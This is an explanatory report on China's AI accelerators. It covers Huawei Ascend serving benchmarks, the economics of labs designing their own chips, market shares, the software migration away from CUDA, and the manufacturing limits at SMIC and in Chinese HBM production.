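Engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts models, tested how well Ascend chips serve DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine they used, which joins 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors across 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Bandwidth between servers is within 3% of bandwidth inside a single server, so software can treat the whole machine as one large computer.

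The team used 256 of the chips: 96 for prefill, in six groups of 16, and 160 for decode, in one group. It pooled the ordinary memory of all the servers into a context cache that any chip could read. Each Ascend 910 contains two dies, and each die in the decode group held one expert. Of the group's 320 dies, 256 held R1's selectable experts, 32 held spare copies to even out the load, and 32 held copies of the expert that every token uses.

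The Ascend 910 does not support the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trained the model, so the team converted the weights to 8-bit integers, which barely changed the model's quality. The converted model scored 90.82 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 91.05 for DeepSeek's own service, and results on 15 other tests were similarly close.

| System | Prefill (tokens/s per chip) | Decode (tokens/s per chip) |
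|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910, CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's profiling test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

An Ascend chip's throughput was about a tenth lower than an H100's in both phases. Zuo and colleagues emphasise throughput per unit of computing power, which is higher for the Ascend. In decode, it produced 1.29 tokens a second for each trillion operations per second of computing power, against 1.10 for the H100. A lab pays for chips and electricity, so throughput per chip matters more to it.

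The comparison is rough. The team measured only the Ascend and took the Nvidia results from other publications, with different batch sizes. DeepSeek's live service also had to handle real traffic. Both the Ascend and the H100 decode figures assume that 70% of the tokens the model guesses ahead turn out to be right. Huawei, which sells the machine, employs most of the team. Even allowing generously for these limitations, the results put a well-tuned Ascend 910 in the same class as the H100 for this model.

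The speed users demand greatly affects the cost of running a model. At about 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens a second for each user, a chip produced 1,943 tokens a second. Getting below 15 milliseconds meant cutting the batch from 96 conversations to 8, and output fell to 538 tokens a second. Serving users more than three times as fast therefore took 3.6 times as many chips for the same total output.

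### Newer measurements

A much smaller team had a harder time with the same family of chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Zheng Yu, 2026) describes serving DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910s at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The team started with the public Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, and had to make twelve patches to it. One bug corrupted the output without causing a crash. Under sustained load the chips failed with memory-address errors, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

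Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell at six. Yu recommends switching off the feature that guesses tokens ahead to improve reliability, though this reduces speed. Both test applications eventually worked, and Yu concluded that the hardware was capable and that the main difficulty was the engineering effort. The study covers one server and one line of software, and Huawei may have fixed some of the bugs since July.

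Memory capacity becomes the main constraint when conversations get long. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 reduce computation by using only the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for each new one. To find them, the model scans an index with an entry for every earlier token, and that index has to stay in HBM. *IndexServe* (2026), a paper from Peking University and Huawei, measured the effect on CloudMatrix384. With more than 120,000 tokens of context, existing software could run only two conversations at a time on each group of chips, even though the configured limit was 16 and the context cache had been moved to ordinary memory.

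The researchers moved the index to a separate pool of chips, and peak output rose to between 2.46 and 10.35 times that of three other serving systems. All the tests ran on Ascend hardware, so they don't allow a comparison with Nvidia, but they show how much performance a software team can still recover from an existing chip. A lab should weigh that before paying for a new one. Prefill runs into the same memory shortage. In *ASAP* (2026), engineers working on CloudMatrix384 limited each device to 8,000 tokens of a prompt because the 64 GB on each die could hold no more.

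### When a custom chip pays for itself

Arisa Liu, an analyst at Taiwan Industry Economics Services, told the South China Morning Post that labs want their own chips for a closer fit between hardware and software and for lower long-term running costs. Chen (2026), in *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models*, also reports warnings about the size of the upfront investment. A lab pays for designers, software and test production before it has a single useful chip, so the number it will eventually use is critical:

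break-even volume = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

If the project costs $500 million and each chip saves $5,000, the lab breaks even at 100,000 chips. If the saving is only $2,500, it needs 200,000.

How much a lab saves by building its own chip depends on the chip's performance as well as its price. A complete CloudMatrix384 costs $8.2 million, according to *Ascend 910*, an online technical reference, or about $21,000 per chip including its share of the network and processors. Suppose a lab spent $500 million upfront and could then build and install its own chip for $13,000. If the chip matched the Ascend, the lab would save $8,000 on each and break even at 62,500 chips. If it did only 80% of the work, each chip would replace $16,800 worth of Ascend, so the lab would save $3,800 on each and break even at about 132,000.

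Most of the saving has to come from the chip's purchase price, because electricity costs relatively little. A chip that draws 600 watts, as the 950PR card reportedly does, uses about 21,000 kilowatt-hours in four years of constant running. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1,700, so halving the chip's power use would save only about $850.

By these calculations, a custom chip makes sense for ByteDance, which bought about 230,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 by Omdia's estimate. It looks doubtful for DeepSeek, which had access to about 50,000 in early 2025 according to SemiAnalysis, unless its demand has grown several-fold. A smaller lab can reduce the fixed cost by working with an established chip designer, and in July Z.ai was in early talks to do so.

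The formula also assumes that the lab could buy other chips instead. If it can't, the relevant comparison is with the revenue it would lose by turning customers away. An Ascend decoding 1,943 tokens a second for a third of the time produces about 20 billion tokens a year, worth $20,000 at $1 per million. A saving of $5,000 is small by comparison. So a lab short of chips might sensibly build its own even at a loss per chip, provided this adds to the total supply. If Chinese foundries and memory makers are already at full capacity, the lab's chips would mostly displace other companies' chips.

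### The risk that models change first

A chip designed around one model offers the largest gains on that model, but it also loses the most when the next model works differently. OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference-only chip built with Broadcom, follows the same reasoning as the Chinese projects. OpenAI (2026) says development took nine months, but *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024. OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026.

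DeepSeek's models changed a lot over the same two years. V3 used 8-bit weights and read the whole context cache. V3.2 added the index that fills the Ascend's memory. V4-Flash activates only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters per token and stores most of its experts in a 4-bit format, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026). The older AMD chips in that study have no 4-bit matrix arithmetic, and neither does the Ascend 910. A custom chip begun in mid-2024 for the DeepSeek models of the day could easily have lacked it too.

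Earlier attempts at inference hardware have had mixed results. The American companies Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the memory bottleneck by putting fast memory on the chip. Language models soon outgrew it, Ma and Patterson write, and both companies had to add external memory. Huawei had better luck with CloudMatrix384, which it began designing before mixture-of-experts models became common. Those models turned out to need the fast links Huawei had chosen.

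Specialising for one phase of inference carries the same uncertainty. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulated systems that use separate pools of chips, possibly of different types, for prefill and decode. These systems beat undivided ones for seven of the eight models tested, but reduced throughput by 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Dividing decode further, between two more pools, helped all eight models, by 5% to 92%.

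A lab that designs both chip and model can reduce the risk by fitting its next model to the chip it already has. DeepSeek chose V3's structure and number formats to suit the H800. This approach may force researchers to pass up ideas that run badly on the hardware. A lab can also keep buying general-purpose chips. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Axios that the company would use Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD alongside Jalapeño (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). A Chinese lab that wanted to do the same would have to buy most of its general-purpose chips from Huawei.

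## Which Chinese companies are designing their own accelerators?

Alibaba and Baidu already run their own accelerators in large numbers and sell them to other companies. ByteDance has worked on a chip for at least two years without announcing it. DeepSeek's project is newer, and only unnamed sources have described it. Z.ai has held early talks with chip designers. Huawei, whose chips these projects would partly replace, sells about two and a half times as many accelerators in China as Alibaba and Baidu together.

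### DeepSeek

News of DeepSeek's chip came out on 7 July 2026. According to three people familiar with the matter, cited in Reuters' *China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026), the chip was for inference only and still at an early stage. One of them said work had begun about a year earlier. DeepSeek was talking to chip-design, foundry and memory companies, so it had probably not yet chosen who would make the chip or supply its memory. It was also hiring chip engineers without posting the jobs. The company did not respond to Reuters.

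Chen also heard about the quiet hiring from two people, who may be the same ones. Wu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek begins in-house AI chip development to cut reliance on NVIDIA* that the team covers chip architecture, verification (testing a design in simulation before manufacture) and software. Wu expects no immediate effect on the market, because going from design to mass production typically takes well over a year.

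OpenAI's experience suggests a longer wait. Its Jalapeño chip was on course to take about two and a half years from the first design work to a limited deployment, with Broadcom's help and unrestricted access to the best foundries. At that pace, a project begun in mid-2025 would reach a limited deployment around the end of 2027. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that DeepSeek had reached tape-out, when a designer sends the finished design to a foundry.

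Since July, news about DeepSeek and chips has mostly concerned Huawei. Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In October, two people said DeepSeek was helping shape the design of Huawei's future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* reports that the aim is to optimise the chips for DeepSeek's models.

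The more Huawei builds what DeepSeek asks for, the less DeepSeek would save by designing its own chip. DeepSeek may still want one, to get a better price from Huawei or to avoid depending on a single supplier.

### Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has deployed its accelerators in volume. Its first AI chip, the Hanguang 800 of 2019, ran trained models inside Alibaba. Alibaba published the specifications of the Zhenwu 810E, a chip in its current line, on its website in January 2026. The 810E has 96 GB of HBM, the same as Nvidia's H20, and exchanges data with other chips at 700 GB/s. Alibaba said it had installed the 810E in several clusters of 10,000 or more chips and that over 400 customers had used it, including the power company State Grid and the carmaker XPeng.

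T-Head's best-documented outside customer is China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator. In September 2025 Chinese state television showed a Unicom data centre in Qinghai province with a contract for 16,384 T-Head chips. Their combined capacity is 1,945 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), or about 119 trillion operations a second per chip. If the contract counts 16-bit operations, as is usual, the T-Head chip does arithmetic at about 80% of the H20's speed.

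Baidu's chips are also in volume production. Baidu owns most of Kunlunxin, which it spun out of its chip team in 2021 and which filed in January 2026 to list in Hong Kong. In April 2025 Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 of its P800 chips. Each performs 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second, slightly more than Huawei's 910B3. In 2025 China Mobile ordered more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) worth of servers built around Kunlun chips.

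Baidu announced two more Kunlun chips in November 2025. It planned to release the M100, for inference, in early 2026 and the M300, for both training and inference, in early 2027. Like Huawei, Baidu divides its chips by task and scheduled the inference chip first.

### ByteDance and Z.ai

More has been reported about ByteDance's chip project than about DeepSeek's, all of it from unnamed sources. In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was designing an accelerator with Broadcom for TSMC to make. In February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was in talks with Samsung to manufacture an inference chip, code-named SeedChip, and to supply memory. ByteDance reportedly expected samples by the end of March and wanted at least 100,000 chips during the year, rising in stages to 350,000. The company said the information about its chip project was inaccurate, without saying which part.

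If the volumes are right, ByteDance's project has the clearest financial case, because it would reach 100,000 chips, the break-even volume in the earlier example, in the first year. But ByteDance has not announced a chip or a customer, and it is unclear whether the March samples arrived.

Z.ai has no chip of its own and perhaps no firm plan for one. Chen cites a July report in The Information that the company was in early talks with Chinese chip-design firms about a custom processor as its daily token usage rose sharply. Z.ai has a stronger reason than most to seek domestic chips because the US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025. American companies therefore need a licence to sell it anything covered by US export rules. ByteDance, by contrast, could get approval for H200s.

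### Huawei

Huawei makes the chips that most of these projects would partly replace. Its Ascend line began in 2018. The 910C is used in the CloudMatrix384, the machine that served DeepSeek-R1. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these machines, which it calls supernodes, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), an account of a speech by its rotating chairman, Wang Tao. At 384 chips each, that is more than 384,000 910Cs.

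The 950 generation followed in 2026. Huawei says machines built on it are in commercial use at scale, but it gave no number. Some Chinese reports say the 1,000 machines Wang mentioned in the speech use the 950, but Wang was referring to the 910C. At least one frontier lab, MiniMax, uses the new generation, running M4 on the 950DT. Reuters reported that orders for the 950 from Chinese technology groups surged after DeepSeek released V4 in April.

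Huawei then brought forward its next chips. A year earlier it had promised the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but Wang said that the 960DT, the version for training and decode, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) gives the 960DT's speed as 2 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 4 in 4-bit, double the 950's.

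Customers will wait longer for complete machines. Huawei will sell the air-cooled 960 supernode from the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one from the fourth (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). These machines will have 4,096 chips (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*), down from 15,488 in the 2025 roadmap. Huawei's 2025 plan also included a 950 machine with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, but the one it showed in July had 1,024. A smaller machine is easier to build and keep running, and few customers can fill the largest.

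Huawei says its strategy is to make money from hardware and give away the software, so a lab that designs its own chip takes business from the part of Huawei's AI effort that earns money. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told staff that the company's computing business aims to become "Nvidia", 李 reports. Nvidia also sells to cloud companies that design their own chips, and its largest customers have kept buying.

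### Cambricon and the other independents

Cambricon, a Beijing company that listed in Shanghai in 2020, is the largest designer outside Huawei and the internet groups. It made its first annual profit in 2025. In December that year, Bloomberg reported that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026 and that ByteDance placed more than half its orders. Cambricon called reports about its customers and capacity misleading. It shipped about 100,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, based on figures from the market-research firm IDC, so the reported target looks out of reach.

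It is followed by Hygon, which also makes server processors, and a group of younger companies that make GPUs or similar chips. Three of them, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren, went public between December 2025 and January 2026. Tencent is a large shareholder in another, Enflame. These companies' chips are used mostly in state-backed data centres and at smaller firms, and no frontier lab has said it trained its flagship model on them.

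### Market shares

The most recent count is IDC's for January to June 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports it, citing Reuters. IDC gives unit numbers for Nvidia and Huawei, which imply a market of about two million accelerators. The other unit numbers below are calculated from that total.

| Supplier | Share of units | Accelerators shipped |
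|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| All others | 19% | about 380,000 |

The "others" include AMD and six more Chinese suppliers, so the Chinese share is between 47% and 66%. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put that share above half. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% before the export controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026).

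Nvidia's 678,000 is hard to explain because the company's licensed sales to China were close to nothing in those six months. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products make up the figure or whether it includes the banned B200 and B300. Smuggling on the scale researchers estimated for 2024 would explain only a small part. Cards below the export thresholds, or servers that Chinese companies bought for use abroad, could account for more. Until IDC breaks the number down, Nvidia's share is the least reliable figure in the table.

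Unit shares also don't account for differences in speed. An H200 does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as eight T-Head 810Es combined, so Nvidia still supplied most of the new computing power if many of its 678,000 chips were H200s or Blackwells, but Huawei did if they were mostly weak cards.

The IDC figures show little of the weakening that Reuters reported in July, when it wrote that Huawei had gained around half of a $50 billion market but was losing share to Alibaba and Baidu. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, up from a little over 300,000 in the first half of 2025. Shipments of non-GPU chips, which include Huawei's Ascend and most of the internet companies' designs, reached 1.016 million units and overtook GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei accounts for more than half of those. So far the in-house chips have mainly taken share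 that Nvidia lost.

### How the chips compare

The table gives speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, the only format with figures for every chip. The figures for Huawei's 950 and 960 are half their published 8-bit speeds. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion 16-bit operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 2024 |
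| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 | 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 3.2 | 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 500 | 128 | 1.6 | 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 500 | 144 | 4.0 | 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 1,000 | 288 (planned) | 9.6 (planned) | 2027 |
| Alibaba Zhenwu 810E | about 119 | 96 | – | 2025 |
| Baidu Kunlun P800 | 345 | – | – | 2024 |

Two years after its release, the H200 still does arithmetic faster than any Chinese chip now on sale, which explains why Chinese labs kept asking for it. The 950DT comes close on memory, with slightly more capacity and 83% of the bandwidth. The gap between the two is fairly small for decode, which is limited by memory speed, but about two to one in the H200's favor for training.

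Huawei's new 950 chip does less 16-bit arithmetic than its older 910C because it has one compute die instead of two. But the 950 can train in DeepSeek's 8-bit floating-point format, which the 910C cannot. A lab using the 910C has to train in 16-bit, which takes twice the memory and runs at half the speed the chip can reach on 8-bit integers. The 950DT is therefore faster for a model like DeepSeek's, with 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second against the 910C's 752 trillion 16-bit ones.

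The 960DT would roughly match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 about three years after that chip appeared, with more memory bandwidth than the B200. Its memory capacity is a little uncertain. Huawei's 2025 roadmap gave 288 GB, but the new supernode's petabyte of HBM works out to about 250 GB for each of its 4,096 chips, though Huawei may have rounded the total down. Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, already has 288 GB at 22 TB/s.

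Huawei makes up some of the difference by using more chips. The 960 supernode would perform 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 22 times as many as a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. It would need 57 times as many chips, all made on Chinese production lines that are already short of capacity.

### Leaving CUDA

A lab that moves to a Chinese chip also has to move its software. CUDA is the set of programming tools and libraries that Nvidia has developed for its GPUs since 2007. Most AI researchers never use it directly. They write a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework, as a sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. PyTorch calls a kernel for each operation, and on an Nvidia machine nearly all the kernels come from Nvidia, whose engineers have spent years making them fast.

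Huawei's equivalent, CANN, supplies its own kernels, and a plug-in makes PyTorch call them, so an ordinary model may need only a few changed lines of code. Frontier labs have more trouble because they write kernels of their own. When DeepSeek invented its sparse attention, which uses only the most relevant earlier tokens, no library had a kernel for it. Someone has to write such a kernel again for each type of chip.

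Translating CUDA code line by line for Huawei's 910C rarely works, because the chip is organised differently from a GPU. In CUDA, a programmer writes the instructions for one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of copies at once. The 910C has separate units for matrix arithmetic and for everything else, and the programmer has to plan how data moves between them. A kernel written without such planning will run, but slowly. Huawei's Eric Xu said in 2025 that the 950 would also support thread-style programming, which should make CUDA code easier to move.

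After the rewrite, engineers still have to check the numerical results. Small rounding differences between two chips can make their results diverge over weeks of training, and a faulty kernel may produce wrong answers without crashing, as the Hong Kong university team in Shenzhen found when it served V4-Flash. Engineers also have to replace the library that passes data between chips, which matters more as the cluster grows.

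Moore Threads and Hygon reduced the work by designing GPUs similar enough to Nvidia's or AMD's that they can convert much existing code, but they have to follow someone else's design. Another approach is to write kernels in a language that compiles for several chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek published kernels for its V3.2-Exp model in TileLang, a language from Peking University, alongside the CUDA versions. It recommended the TileLang versions for research, where writing code quickly matters more than running it quickly.

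Huawei hopes outsiders will do some of the remaining work. It promised in 2025 to make CANN open-source, and by September 2026 it counted more than 5,200 monthly active developers in the CANN community, according to 黄 (2026) in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*. 李 adds that 61% of them now come from outside Huawei, outnumbering its employees for the first time. That is progress, but from a low base, since Nvidia counts millions of developers.

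Chinese chipmakers now also prepare to run some models before their release. When the Chinese AI company SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November, more than ten chip suppliers had it running the same day, including Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Biren and Moore Threads. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents this as a sign of closer coordination. Loop-9B presumably has about 9 billion parameters, small enough to fit on one chip, so running it is weak evidence that these suppliers can serve a model spread over hundreds of chips.

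### Which models train on Chinese chips

Models now routinely run on Chinese chips, but frontier models are still rarely trained on them. The hardest part of training is pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from raw text on thousands of chips at once. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the base model for R1, on Nvidia H800s, but R1 was running on Huawei's Ascend chips within weeks of its release.

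DeepSeek tried and failed to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use them. The training runs kept having technical problems, and DeepSeek could not complete a successful one even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to its offices. People in the industry blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weak software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Ascend for inference, and released the model later than planned. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the failures under sustained load that Yu's team encountered on the same generation of chips.

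DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, was a partial success. DeepSeek adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei said its processors were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version. Huawei did not say the same of V4-Pro, the flagship. The part it referred to could be anything from a share of the pre-training to a late round of fine-tuning.

Other companies have trained complete models on domestic hardware, though none of them leads the field:

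- Huawei pre-trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025.
- Z.ai trained GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026, on Ascend from start to finish.
- The speech-recognition company iFlytek and the operator China Telecom both say they trained large language models entirely on domestic chips.
- Baidu trained its Qianfan-VL models, which read images as well as text, on a cluster of more than 5,000 P800s. The larger versions started from Meta's Llama, so Baidu did not have to pre-train the language part from nothing.

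The Information reported in September 2025 that Alibaba had begun training smaller models on its own chips. According to 黄, Huawei says that more than 40 models have been trained natively on its Ascend chips and that its platform is the only Chinese one that supports pre-training. Huawei sells the hardware, and its count comes without a list of models that outsiders could check. In July 2025 an anonymous group alleged that one of Huawei's smaller Pangu models was a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied.

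Low efficiency explains much of the caution. A training cluster never reaches its theoretical speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. Huawei's engineers reported using 30% of the available computing capacity when they trained Pangu Ultra MoE. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s, although Llama 3 uses all its parameters for every token and is easier to spread over many chips. The losses grow on clusters of 100,000 chips. Huawei says that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional designs, and that its new interconnect raises the usable share of computing capacity from 20% to 35%. A larger estimate presented at the same conference, a 2.75-fold gain, came from a simulation.

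DeepSeek V5 will be a much harder test. DeepSeek plans to train the model mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027, according to Li (2026), *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. By the measure US export rules use, about 4,000 of the chips would equal the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3. Only four of the machines Huawei showed in July would supply that many, but V3 is two years old, and V4-Pro already has well over twice as many parameters. Training V5 will probably require tens of thousands of 950s to work together for weeks, with software that can withstand a load the 910 could not handle in 2025.

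## Can China manufacture enough AI chips?

China makes many AI chips, but not nearly enough to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with a combined computing power less than 4% of that of the chips Nvidia will ship. Chinese foundries can make the processors, but slowly and with many rejects. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer, and much of Huawei's supply is still foreign-made memory that it bought before US export controls or got from smugglers.

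### From design to server

An accelerator starts as a design file. A foundry takes hundreds of steps to pattern the design onto a wafer, a 300-millimetre silicon disc. Machines cut the wafer into rectangular dies and test which ones work. A packaging company then mounts the good dies beside stacks of HBM on an interposer, a slice of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. The finished package goes onto a board, which goes into a server.

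| Step | Chinese suppliers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | SMIC; Huawei is building its own factories | No extreme-ultraviolet machines, many faulty dies |
| HBM | CXMT; XMC on a smaller scale | Low yield, restricted tools, a late start |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | A failed package wastes good dies and memory |
| Servers and clusters | Huawei, for its own chips | Linking thousands of chips reliably |

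JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from start to finish, compared with three on similar processes at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At that pace, a designer that underestimates demand in January could not get more chips until about September.

### Small features without extreme-ultraviolet machines

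According to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), Shanghai-based SMIC is China's largest foundry and the only one there with a 7-nanometre-class process. (Names like "7 nanometre" label a generation of technology and don't measure any part of the chip.) TSMC and Samsung make their newest chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

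A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, numerical aperture measures how much light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. SMIC's best machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres, with water between lens and wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. That limits the half-pitch to about 36 nanometres, which would put lines 72 nanometres apart, and in practice they end up nearly 80 nanometres apart. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre-class chip are about 40 nanometres apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print them in one exposure.

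SMIC closes the gap with multipatterning. It prints lines 80 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film and etches away the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. This halves the spacing to 40 nanometres, and repeating the process halves it again to 20. Further exposures then cut the long lines into the segments the circuit needs.

TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way too, so the method works. But each extra round needs more deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, which keeps the wafer in the factory longer and ties up machines that could process other wafers. Each round can also introduce defects. If 20 extra steps each spoiled 1% of the dies, the factory would lose about 18% of its output. The successive patterns must also line up to within a few nanometres, because a small shift can short-circuit neighbouring wires.

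SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only about 20%, and doubts that SMIC will get past the equivalent of 5 nanometres before 2030. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor made on N+3, showed progress on density but a large gap in power efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

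### How many good dies a wafer gives

AI chips are large, and large dies suffer most from defects. Because dies are rectangular and wafers round, some silicon at the edge goes to waste. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter d is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ die area − πd ÷ √(2 × die area)

A 300 mm wafer holds 88 − 24, or about 64, dies of 800 square millimetres. If 30% of them work, the foundry gets 19 good dies from the wafer. At 60% it gets 38, for the same machine time and nearly the same cost.

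SMIC does not publish yields for these chips. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield on its Ascend chips to about 40%, from 20% a year earlier, and was aiming for 60%.

Designers can raise yield by making dies smaller. If defects land at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−die area × defect density). A yield of 30% at 800 square millimetres implies about 0.15 defects per square centimetre. On the same production line, 37% of 665-square-millimetre dies and 55% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work.

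Huawei seems to have made this trade with its Ascend 950. Epoch AI describes the chip as having two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, though some accounts count only one. The older 910C had two of about 665 square millimetres. At 0.15 defects per square centimetre, a wafer would give enough good dies for about 15 of the 910C or 39 of the 950. Huawei had less reason to use smaller dies for the 910C because many of them came from TSMC, whose lines have fewer defects.

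### Is SMIC's capacity the limit?

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need only a small part of that capacity. At 78 good dies per wafer, a million 950s would take about 2,100 wafers a month, or twice that if the yield were half as high. SemiAnalysis concluded that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025.

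Liang and Li (2026) took the opposite view in July. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, they see SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than the skill of Chinese designers. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless SemiAnalysis overestimated the capacity or phone processors take most of it. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that Huawei's phones use the same family of processes, so SMIC can give Cambricon more wafers only by taking them from another important customer. Huawei will probably still get the wafers it needs, but a small designer may not.

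SMIC's strong financial results are weak evidence that it can make enough AI chips. The company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices, but that figure covers all its factories, most of which make older kinds of chip. In the third quarter it had record revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited AI-related demand for power, specialty-memory and controller chips, according to the state-media report *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). Those chips are used alongside accelerators and don't need a 7-nanometre process. Hsiao (2026) likewise argues in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries earn money on older processes but still lag in lithography, high-end measuring tools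 and the most advanced chips.

### Memory is scarcer

ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides HBM manufacturing into the DRAM dies that hold the data, a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that binds them into a stack. A stack usually has eight or twelve DRAM dies, and one bad layer can ruin it. If 90% of layers were good, 43% of eight-layer stacks and 28% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

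ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, has sent samples of HBM3E, an advanced type of DRAM, to several Chinese chip designers and planned to start limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20–30% of its chips meet specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to two people cited in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chipmakers can't get enough memory any other way. On unofficial channels, HBM can sell for several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their chip prices by 20–50%.

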